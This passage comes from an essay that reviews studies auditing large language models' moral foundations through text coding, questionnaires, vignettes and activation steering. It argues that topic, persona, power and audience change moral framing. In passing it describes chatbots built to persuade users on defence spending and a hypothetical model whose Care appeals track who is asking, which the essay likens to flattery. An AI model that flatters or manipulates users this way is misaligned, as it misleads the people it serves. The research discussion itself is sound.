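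Each of the 90 replies received a profile with eleven parts. These are ethical perspectives such as utilitarianism, Kantian duty and care ethics, so the profile can't be translated into moral foundations. The score for each part is:

*Score = similarity + 0.4 × dictionary score*

The similarity term measures how close the reply's sentences are in meaning to a few standard sentences expressing that perspective. The dictionary term comes from keyword counts. The program then scales the eleven scores so that they add up to one.

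The replies fell into three clusters, which Mahajan interprets as rule-based, balanced and pragmatic styles of moral reasoning. To test whether the clusters depended on the dictionary, Mahajan reduced its weight from 0.4 to zero and repeated the analysis. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.475, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mahajan considers the clusters robust on this basis, but with an index this low, a good number of replies must have changed groups. Mahajan had also chosen the weight of 0.4 partly because it gave the most consistent clustering.

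Some of the differences between models also seem to reflect the length of their replies. QwQ used an average of 9.4 moral terms per reply and DeepSeek-R1 used 8.4. But the published averages imply that QwQ wrote about 68 sentences per reply and DeepSeek-R1 about 33, so DeepSeek-R1 used nearly twice as many moral terms per sentence. The models did not differ significantly in how evenly their profiles were spread over the eleven parts.

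A related measure, which used word lists to divide each reply's safety language into five concerns, varied clearly with topic. Collective welfare made up 33 to 47 per cent of that language in the disease dilemma, depending on the model, and at most 13 per cent in the other two dilemmas. One would expect a question about public health to produce more welfare language, whichever concern the reply prioritises.

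### Ratings compared with people's

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares models with people, which the six-model study did not do. The paper covers 21 models from six companies and 116 vignettes, each presented in a separate query so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. For each foundation, Kirgis subtracted the average rating in a US survey from the model's rating and averaged the differences.

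The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, so much of the gap between Fairness and Loyalty in the six-model study probably comes from the vignettes. But the models were harsher than people about Care, Fairness and Liberty, and more lenient about Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. The difference was largest for Loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. The human baseline is a single average, though, so it can't show whether any model falls outside the range of individual Americans' views.

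Kirgis suggests that the Loyalty vignettes may often set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to favor. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, which is disloyal but also frank. A model could rate this as less wrong because it favors frankness, even if it also gives weight to group loyalty. A low Loyalty score would then partly measure how much the model favors honesty, which the foundations don't cover.

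Kirgis also used FrameAxis to score the comments in which models explained their ratings. Like SemAxis, FrameAxis scores a comment's words along a line from vice to virtue. Models from xAI used less Care and Fairness language than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which fits their ratings. This agreement is encouraging for text coding, but Kirgis judged it by comparing charts. The comments and ratings were also not independent, because each comment came straight after the rating it explained.

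Questionnaire audits have produced different results. In the early study by Abdulhai and colleagues, GPT-3's answers tended to resemble those of conservatives. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a DeepSeek chat model and an open model called Wizard-Vicuna on the agree-or-disagree statements from the 2009 research. The table gives the difference between the models' average agreement and that of each human group, on a six-point scale.

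| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 |
| Sanctity | +1.70 | +0.65 |

For every foundation, the models agreed with the statements more strongly than both groups did. When the researchers told the models to answer as a conservative, the answers differed significantly from the neutral ones only for Fairness. Telling the models to answer as a liberal lowered their agreement with the Authority and Sanctity statements by more than 1.5 points.

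A respondent who agrees with almost anything will look conservative on this test, because liberals stand out mainly by agreeing less with the binding statements. The results therefore don't establish that the models are conservative by default. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues mention a general tendency to agree as one possible explanation. They could test it by adding reverse-worded statements, such as "A soldier should refuse an order he thinks is wrong." The scale is also unclear, because the researchers describe answers from 1 to 6 but their printed prompt asks for 0 to 5. An error in converting between them would be larger than most of the gaps in the table.

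Detailed personas moved the scores further. Models playing conservative characters, such as a 61-year-old who owns a hardware store in Iowa, scored about 1.4 points higher than real conservatives on both Authority and Sanctity. The direction of the change can depend on the persona. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised the models' average scores for Authority and Sanctity, another raised Loyalty and Fairness, and a third lowered most of the foundations.

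### Whether questionnaires and vignettes agree

The models scored lower than people on the binding foundations when tested with vignettes, but higher when tested with questionnaire statements. The two studies used different sets of models, though both included Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Oliver and colleagues asked their six models to sum up their own politics, coders classed 21 of the 30 answers as progressive, which is consistent with the vignette results.

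Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, tested whether a model's MFQ answers agree with its ratings of moral vignettes. They gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ and 68 vignettes in the same conversation, with 100 runs in each order. They then used the five questionnaire scores from each run to predict that run's vignette ratings. In an earlier study of people, questionnaire scores had explained 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in vignette ratings, and each foundation's score had predicted the ratings for its own vignettes. In the two models, the scores explained about 10 per cent at most, and a foundation's score was rarely a useful predictor of the ratings for its own vignettes. Claude's Sanctity score did predict its Sanctity ratings, but it also predicted the ratings for every other foundation.

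Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models are hypocritical, by which they mean that the models endorse a value in the abstract without applying it to concrete cases. A weakness of their comparison with people is that each data point in the human study came from a different person, and people differ in what they care about, while each data point in the model study came from another run of the same model.

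If a model had coherent values and its answers varied only through random sampling, its score on the Loyalty questions in a given run would be unrelated to how harshly it judged the Loyalty vignettes in that run. One person who took both tests a hundred times might produce much the same result. The models had their earlier answers in their context, so the study shows that those answers had little effect on the later ones, but not that the models' values conflict. A better test would check, across many models, whether those with high Loyalty scores on the questionnaire also judge disloyalty more harshly.

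Oliver and colleagues consider the divergence unsurprising, because the questionnaire measures support for abstract principles and the vignettes measure judgments of particular acts. This explanation would apply even if the test were perfect. The two measures also diverge in people, whose questionnaire scores left at least 62 per cent of the variation in their vignette ratings unexplained. A person may sincerely believe in equal opportunity and still oppose inheritance tax, because they also value parents' wish to provide for their children. Oliver and colleagues cite research in which abstract thinking strengthened people's individualizing concerns and concrete thinking strengthened their binding ones.

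This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but it doesn't explain why models score above people on one instrument and below them on the other. Kirgis compared models with people who had answered the same kind of question, as did Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, so the human baselines already include any effect that abstraction has on people. The models' tendency to agree with statements is a more likely explanation.

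The reply also creates a problem for text coding. If abstract and concrete judgments differ, the moral language in a chatbot's essay on loyalty is a poor guide to the advice it would give a woman whose brother has stolen from his employer. An audit would have to sample both kinds of text and report the results separately. A model's choices may differ from both kinds of judgment. Oliver and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ji and colleagues in which neither questionnaire nor vignette scores predicted how models chose between moral statements.

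### Order, labels and wording

Some disagreement between measures comes from features of the test unrelated to morality, such as the order of its parts. Nunes and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered the questionnaire more consistently when the questionnaire came before the vignettes. With Claude 2.1, they had to discard 41 of 100 runs when the vignettes came first, but only one when the questionnaire came first.

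The labels on the options can affect the results even more. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's apparent preferences. Swapping the two labels also changed the results noticeably.

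The original scenarios made this worse because they did not distribute the characters evenly between the labels. If a model always answers "Case 1", and Case 1 saves the younger group in 60 per cent of the scenarios, the model will appear to favour the young even though it responded only to the label. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several dimensions. These were older models and the dilemmas were not about moral foundations, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current audits. The models answered reliably when the scenario contained no real dilemma, which suggests that labels have most influence when the moral considerations are closely balanced.

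Coding free text has the advantage of avoiding option labels, but the wording of the question can still affect the answer. Oh and Demberg cite work by Röttger and colleagues, who found that models may respond differently to "Do you support X?" than to an imagined situation in which X happens. An auditor should therefore ask each question in several ways and reverse the order of any alternatives. "Should I report my brother or keep quiet?" and "Should I keep quiet or report my brother?" ought to produce similar moral profiles. If they don't, a difference of the same size between two chatbots is weak evidence that the chatbots themselves differ.

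### Looking for foundations inside the model

Researchers can also look for the foundations in a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 open models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, using about 200 short scenarios per foundation. For Care, they averaged the activations for the Care scenarios and subtracted the average for the comparison scenarios. This gave them a direction in which the model's activations tend to move when a text is about Care.

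They checked these directions on Reddit comments that people had labelled. In all seven base models, which were trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, comments labelled with a given foundation tended to lie further along its direction than comparison texts did. The separation was sometimes slight, and it was clearest for Authority and weakest for Loyalty. Loyalty also had the least stable ratings in the six-model study and the largest gap from the human average in Kirgis's, although those studies used different models.

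Yu and colleagues then added a foundation's direction to a model's activations while it answered the MFQ-2. This raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting the direction lowered it. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change in score was roughly proportional to the amount they added or subtracted.

This is good evidence that the categories correspond to something in the models, which makes them more reasonable labels for model text. Yu and colleagues' further claim, that the results explain how moral values are anchored inside models, is harder to accept. A model also needs to represent Sanctity to explain why a believer objects to cremation, whatever it would advise the family to do. Changing the activations shows that a direction can influence the model's answers, but not how much it normally does.

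Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate detector for each of six foundations, including Liberty, in three small base models. Each detector gives a direction in the activations. The directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine of 0.26 between them in the main model, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the shared part reflects emotional language as well as morality.

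The directions did not divide into individualizing and binding groups. Care most often paired with Sanctity, perhaps because both involve protecting something vulnerable. However, the test could hardly have confirmed the division, because six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10. Kirgis found partial support for the division in the ratings of different models. Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity tended to rise and fall together, but Care was strongly related to Sanctity and Authority and not to Fairness. This is another reason not to merge Care and Fairness into one individualizing score.

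Dilemmas were harder to break down into foundations. Reblitz-Richardson also trained detectors on cases where two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations together accounted for only about 12 per cent of the direction for the dilemma. A text coder that reports both Care and Authority in a reply about the nurse may likewise miss most of what matters, including which concern prevailed.

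Steering a model's activations could also help test text coding. Yu and colleagues measured how steering affected ratings, but an auditor could strengthen the Loyalty direction, ask for ordinary advice and have people code the replies. If the model used more Loyalty language but gave the same advice, that would be direct evidence that a foundation's share of the text can change without a change in what the model recommends.

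## How the speaker's situation changes the moral frame

A hospital and a law firm could build chatbots on the same model and get very different moral foundations profiles from them, because patients and clients ask about different things. The difference in moral language would be real, but it would not be evidence that the chatbots have different values. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Coding records the moral frames in a text.
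2. A speaker's frames depend on the topic, the task, the speaker's role, the audience and the speaker's position of power or constraint, as well as on the speaker's values.
3. For a chatbot, users and operators (the companies that deploy a model under their own instructions) set most of these.
4. Therefore, a difference in frame counts between two chatbots shows a difference in values only if their situations match.

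An auditor who knew exactly how much each situation changes a model's moral frames could correct for a mismatch between two models' situations, but nobody has those figures. Matching the situations is also not enough by itself, because a stock safety phrase can make two models score differently even in identical situations. The case for matching depends mostly on the claim that situations change frames a great deal, in both people and models.

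Suppose a prison keeps everyone in their cells after a fight. A prisoner writes to the governor, "We've been locked up 23 hours a day for a month. Nobody has the right to take what freedom we have left." A guard writes, "Two men went to hospital. The doors stay shut until people obey orders again." An annotator would code the prisoner's letter as Liberty and the guard's mainly as Authority.

A year later, the prison service has forbidden guards to talk to reporters, and the prisoner runs the kitchen. Now the guard writes, "What I say in my own time is my business." The prisoner tells a new helper, "When I say knives down, you put the knife down." The two men's labels have swapped, though both may have the same values as before. Each appeals to freedom when others control him and to order when he is responsible for what happens.

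### Power, audience and persuasion

People's language partly reflects their moral concerns. Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, compared 107,798 Facebook updates by 2,691 people with those people's answers to the MFQ. Predictions based on the updates explained between 4 per cent (Fairness) and 21 per cent (Purity) of the variation in concern for each foundation, equivalent to correlations of about 0.2 and 0.46.

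Openly moral words were a less dependable guide, and their use did not vary with concern for Loyalty or Authority. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of almost the same number of people, found that people who cared more about Authority used less vice language. A simple count of moral words could therefore make people who care more about Authority appear to care less.

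The speaker's situation does not explain everything that the Facebook updates failed to predict. The MFQ has its own errors, and each person contributed only about 40 updates on average. Still, someone who read 40 of a stranger's posts would learn very little about how much that stranger cares about Fairness.

Politicians provide a better test of the situation's effect because their position changes on known dates. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, scored 687,360 tweets by members of Congress from January 2016 to January 2018. Democrats used more moral language than Republicans for every foundation, including Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. If frames directly reflected values, this would mean that Democrats cared more about authority and purity than Republicans did, which contradicts most questionnaire results. But Republicans controlled both chambers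 throughout those two years, so the effect of being a Democrat could not be separated from the effect of being out of power.

Wang and Inbar therefore also scored 2,630,688 speeches from 1981 to 2017, a period in which control of each chamber changed hands. Democrats used more moral language than Republicans only for the virtue sides of Care and Fairness. The minority party in each chamber used more of most kinds of moral language, and this effect did not differ reliably between the parties. The exception in both chambers was the virtue side of Authority, which Wang and Inbar measured by similarity to words such as "obey", "respect" and "tradition". The majority used this language more, since a party in charge, like the guard, has more reason to ask for obedience.

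Wang and Inbar suggest that a party out of power needs to rally its supporters and defend its identity. It may also talk about different subjects, but that would be an effect of its situation too. Their scoring method, distributed dictionary representations, raises a more serious doubt because it barely distinguished one foundation from another in the manifestos Stecker and Hopp studied. The minority's higher scores may therefore partly reflect a general rise in moral language, though that can't be the whole explanation, because the virtue side of Authority moved in the opposite direction.

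Holding office may also affect moral language. Sterling and Jost (2018), in *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, analysed 11 million tweets by nearly 25,000 Americans and found that conservatives expressed more concern than liberals about Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Among members of Congress, however, the pattern for Loyalty and Purity was reversed. More liberal members used more language for every foundation except Authority, according to Wang and Inbar's summary of the same research. This is weaker evidence than a change of majority, since people who win elections may differ from other citizens in their values as well as their jobs.

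The audience can change how much people moralise. Michalis Mamakos and colleagues compared Reddit users' writing in political forums on their own side with their writing in mixed forums about subjects such as parenting and music. *Moral tone of right-wing Redditors varies by context* (Dolan, 2025) reports that right-leaning users linked politics with morality much more strongly among allies, while left-leaning users did so to a similar degree in both places. An auditor could not correct for audience by subtracting the same amount from every speaker's score, because the audience affected one group far more than the other.

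People sometimes try to persuade an audience by borrowing its moral terms, which psychologists call moral reframing. For *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (2024), Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop for conservatives who were not very worried about the environment. They could open with a message in liberal terms or one in conservative terms, both of which the researchers had written with the help of the original MFD. They chose the conservative message 73 per cent of the time. A coder would find binding foundations in that message and could easily mistake the liberals who chose it for conservatives.

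Participants who chose the conservative message said they did so because it would work. On average, participants felt that the liberal message was truer to who they were, whichever one they had chosen. Their audience had led most of them to use a different moral frame, though their values had not changed.

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe two earlier studies by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer in which people wrote messages to political opponents, and fewer than 10 per cent appealed to the opponents' values. Most people seem to argue in their own moral terms by default, which is one reason a person's moral frame gives some information about their values. This may not hold for a chatbot, because a user can change its moral terms with one sentence.

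### Models with an assigned identity or position

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) tested whether a political label in the prompt changes a model's moral vocabulary. The study used 2,000 short scenarios from the Moral Stories dataset and 1,000 from the ETHICS dataset. Simmons wrote four prompts for each scenario, asking the model to explain, as a liberal or a conservative would, why the act was moral or immoral. Three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families and one from Meta's OPT family answered all 12,000 prompts in about 50 words each.

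Simmons scored the answers with the original MFD, MFD 2.0 and the eMFD, and calculated each foundation's share of the total moral score. He then subtracted the conservative answer's share from the liberal answer's share for the same scenario and verdict. He averaged these differences for each combination of five foundations, four models and three dictionaries, which gave 60 effects. In 49 of them, the liberal label raised the share of Care or Fairness, or the conservative label raised the share of Loyalty, Authority or Sanctity, as the 2009 hypothesis predicts. The other 11 went in the opposite direction, but each was smaller than one percentage point.

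The count of 49 out of 60 makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the three dictionaries scored the same answers and a rise in one foundation's share has to lower another's. But the comparison was sound, since both answers in a pair came from the same model and concerned the same scenario and verdict. The political label is therefore the best explanation for a consistent difference. Someone given the liberal answers in one file and the conservative answers in another might well think two models with different values had written them.

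Simmons also found that topic affected the words a model used. One of the GPT-3.5 models used more of a foundation's words on scenarios that clearly involved only that foundation than it did across a balanced set, and this held for all five foundations. The models tested are now old, so an auditor would need new tests to know how large these effects are in current models.

Tests on later models gave similar results. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 on 131 Reddit disputes that had split human judges. The models were assigned 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. Conservative personas put more weight on Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity, and liberal personas on Care and Fairness. Politics and personality had the strongest effects. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, by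 contrast, had found that simply telling a model to answer as a conservative had little effect, so the size of the effect depends on the wording and the measure.

In a smaller test, Liu and colleagues told two of the models which person in the dispute they were. The models rated blame on a scale from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the other party is to blame).

| Position given to the model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
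|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

When placed in one party's position, both models shifted blame to the other party, and their ratings differed by about 1.5 points between the two positions. Reversing the order of the two answers moved the observer's average by only 0.13 points for GPT-4o and 0.34 for Llama, so the format cannot explain most of the effect. These results are verdicts, not moral frames, and a model told to imagine being someone should be expected to take that person's side. But operators often assign a chatbot a side, such as the landlord's at a letting agency or the tenant's at a tenants' union.

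Chatbots can also adopt another group's moral terms on request. *Moral reframing of political issues by AI chatbots* (Parmelee, 2025) used the eMFD to analyse morally reframed arguments that five popular chatbots wrote on ten political issues. The public description of the dataset gives the method but no findings. The scores measure how the chatbots carried out an instruction to reframe. The eMFD scores even neutral text above zero, so the results would also need a comparison with arguments that the same chatbots wrote without the instruction.

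### Ordinary use and refusals

In ordinary use, the user's request often changes the values a model expresses, much as an assigned persona would. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) used Claude models to label the values that Claude expressed in 308,210 conversations about subjective matters. The labels, which are not moral foundations, varied strongly with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics.

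The values Claude expressed also varied with those the user expressed. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values in 20.1 per cent of conversations, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted them. The labels don't record who mentioned a value first, but the user normally opens the conversation, so the influence probably ran mostly from user to model.

A chatbot sometimes has to explain its own restrictions. It is then in the position of both men in the prison, because it works under rules made by others and refuses things to the user. No study seems to have coded moral foundations in models' explanations of their own restrictions. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted or redirected a user. Those statements were mostly about ethics and knowledge, such as preventing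 harm or being intellectually honest.

If the same is true of moral frames, a model's Care score will depend partly on how often people ask it for dangerous things. Two copies of one model would get different profiles if one served a school and the other a website popular with would-be hackers.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot why it won't discuss a rival's loans. "The bank has told me not to" would probably get an Authority label, while "I could mislead you and cost you money" would get Care. "I'm not free to talk about that" contains a Liberty word but doesn't clearly appeal to freedom. Coding would show how the chatbot justifies the restriction to the customer, but not whether the model would follow it without being told to. The bank may also have written the chatbot's answer itself.

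An auditor could learn more by keeping the restriction the same and changing its source, from the bank in one version to a law in another. If the chatbot used Care both times, at least its use of Care would not depend on who made the rule.

### Identical behaviour, different scores

Suppose two models use Care frames in 60 per cent of their replies to medical questions and 10 per cent of their replies about contracts. They behave identically, but 80 per cent of model A's traffic is medical and only 20 per cent of model B's. If each model handles only these two kinds of question, its overall score is:

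*Care score = medical share × Care rate in medical replies + contract share × Care rate in contract replies*

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical share of replies | 80% | 20% |
| Care frames in medical replies | 60% | 60% |
| Care frames in contract replies | 10% | 10% |
| Care frames overall | 50% | 20% |

Model A scores 50 per cent (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10), and model B scores 20 per cent (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10). An auditor who saw only the totals would report that A appeals to Care two and a half times as often as B.

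The totals can even reverse a real difference, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. If B used Care frames in 70 per cent of its medical replies and 20 per cent of its contract replies, it would appeal to Care more than A on both kinds of question, but its overall score would be 30 per cent, below A's 50.

An auditor who knows what each reply was about can calculate what both models would score on the same mix of topics. In the original example, with half medical and half contract questions, both would score 35 per cent. But this corrects only for differences the auditor has recorded. If A's medical users are mostly cancer patients and B's are mostly runners with sore knees, labelling both groups "medical" leaves that difference uncorrected.

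In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared three of the company's models, which newer ones have since followed. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from the three models and 20 languages, and placed each on four scales, one of which ran from deference to caution. They controlled statistically for the task and the values the user expressed, as well as the topic.

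On that scale, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet one about six times in ten. The difference that remained between the models after the adjustment was therefore small compared with the variation between conversations. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, all four scales together captured only about 15 per cent of the variation that remained after the controls. Sonnet 4.6, one of the models compared, also assigned the labels.

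The same study found that Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic found differences even after controlling for what people had asked. This suggests that audits comparing two chatbots should match them by their users' languages, though few auditors would think to do so.

### Giving both models the same prompts

A paired design removes the difference in traffic instead of adjusting for it. The auditor gives both models the same prompts under the same operator instructions. People or a tested classifier then code the replies with the model's identity hidden. On the medical and contract questions above, A and B would then get the same score, apart from chance.

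Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose models X and Y each answer the same 200 prompts once. Both use a Care frame for 75 prompts, neither does for another 75, only X does for 35 and only Y does for 15. X therefore uses the frame for 55 per cent of prompts and Y for 45 per cent. Because the models answered the same prompts, the 95 per cent interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 3 to 17 points. With a different random set of 200 prompts for each model, it would run from about 0 to 20 points.

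The auditor can then write two versions of each prompt that differ in one feature of the situation. For example, a lodger has lost his job and owes two months' rent. In one version the landlord asks what to do, and in the other the lodger asks. The table gives invented results for 200 disputes of this kind.

| Share of replies with a Care frame | Landlord asks | Lodger asks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
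| Model X | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Model Y | 55% | 55% | 55% |

X and Y appeal to Care equally often on average, but X does so far more often when the person in trouble is the one asking. X would look less caring than Y if a letting agency used it, and more caring if a tenants' union did.

Other versions could change the operator's instructions, the user's politics or the identity assigned to the model, while keeping everything else the same. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) used this approach to study political persuasion between models. A simulated user argued for a fixed position using a particular political camp's arguments. When the position was conservative, the other model ended up adopting it in 37.0 per cent of cases with a left-wing user but only 10.8 per cent with a radical right-wing one. Looking only at the position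 would have missed the effect of the user's politics and arguments.

The design needs a coder that does not react to the changed words. MFD 2.0, for example, would be unsuitable for a pair that replaced "mother" with "father". Changing one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only when features are combined. A model might respond normally to a nurse, and to other users on a hospital's website, but start quoting rules when a nurse asks on that website. Testing every combination of five features with two versions each takes 32 versions of every prompt, so an auditor may have to choose the combinations that matter most in actual use.

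### Whether large samples solve the problem

Differences in situation average out over many replies only if both chatbots meet the same mix of situations. Otherwise, more replies make the result more precise without removing the bias, as with a coder's systematic errors. In the traffic example, a million replies from each chatbot would give Care scores very close to 50 and 20 per cent.

Wang and Inbar had hundreds of thousands of tweets, but the Democrats were in the minority throughout the period they covered. Even more tweets from that period could not have separated the effect of party from the effect of power.

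Averaging works when each request goes to a randomly chosen model, because the models then receive nearly the same mix of topics, languages, users and other features, even ones nobody has thought to record. Developers can easily run such a test, but most outside auditors can't, so paired prompts are their practical substitute.

### Values as patterns across situations

A better objection is that if a value is itself a pattern across situations, the way frames vary with the situation is part of what the auditor wants to know. Someone who values loyalty will talk about it more at a colleague's funeral than at a garage. Subtracting the effect of the situation would then remove some of the evidence for the value.

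This is a valid objection to the overall score, but not to matching situations. Models X and Y have the same average but clearly different patterns, and the auditor could discover that only by putting both through the same situations. Huang and colleagues found that "transparency" and "helpfulness" varied relatively little between tasks in Claude's conversations, while many other values appeared mainly in particular contexts. An average over all conversations would mix the two kinds of value.

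However, a stable pattern of moral frames is not always evidence of the value they name. Model X's appeals to Care might depend on who is asking, which would look more like flattery than concern for people in trouble. To distinguish the two, the auditor has to vary both details that should matter to someone who cares and details that should not. For example, Care should become more prominent if the lodger has a sick child, but should not depend on whether the user says they vote left or right. A model whose answers change with the child but not the vote gives better evidence of a value than one that does the reverse, whatever their average scores.

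The auditor should also record the advice in each version, since a model could mention the sick child every time and still advise immediate eviction.

### Effects on readers

Moral frames may influence readers regardless of the model's values, so an auditor concerned with influence has little need to match situations across models. Model A's users read Care appeals in 50 per cent of replies and model B's users in 20 per cent, and sampling real traffic is the right way to measure that exposure. The result would change if the users changed.

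Whether a frame influences readers is a separate question. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that framing alone can change people's views on spending. In the study, 336 Americans rated how much the government should spend on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8, before and after talking to one of three chatbots. Average support fell by 0.44 points with a chatbot that favoured lower spending and by 0.25 with a neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with a chatbot that favoured higher spending. Only the rise differed reliably from the change with the neutral chatbot.

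The instructions that Wise and colleagues printed do not support their conclusion about framing. They told one chatbot to persuade users to cut the military budget and another to persuade them to raise it, both by drawing on fiscal conservatism. The chatbots therefore differed in stance but not in assigned value. The experiment shows that a chatbot arguing for a side can move opinion, at least immediately after the conversation, but it cannot show that the moral frame caused the change.

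They also report that some users moved away from the views of a chatbot whose values clashed with their own. About 34 per cent of conservatives wanted more defence spending after talking to the chatbot that argued for less, compared with 26 per cent after talking to the neutral one. Each group had 35 conservatives, so the difference is three people.

Studies of human-written messages test the effect of frames more directly because they keep the stance the same. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe a 2013 experiment by Feinberg and Willer in which an environmental message about pollution and purity raised conservatives' support to about the level of liberals'. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla judge the evidence for moral reframing positive overall, but cite several studies that found little or no effect.

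The spending experiment could separate the effect of moral frame from the effect of stance with four chatbots. Two would argue for a larger defence budget and two for a smaller one. In each pair, one would appeal to the safety of civilians and the other to loyalty to the country. If both appeals moved opinions equally far, the moral frame would not explain the change, even if a coder could clearly detect that frame.
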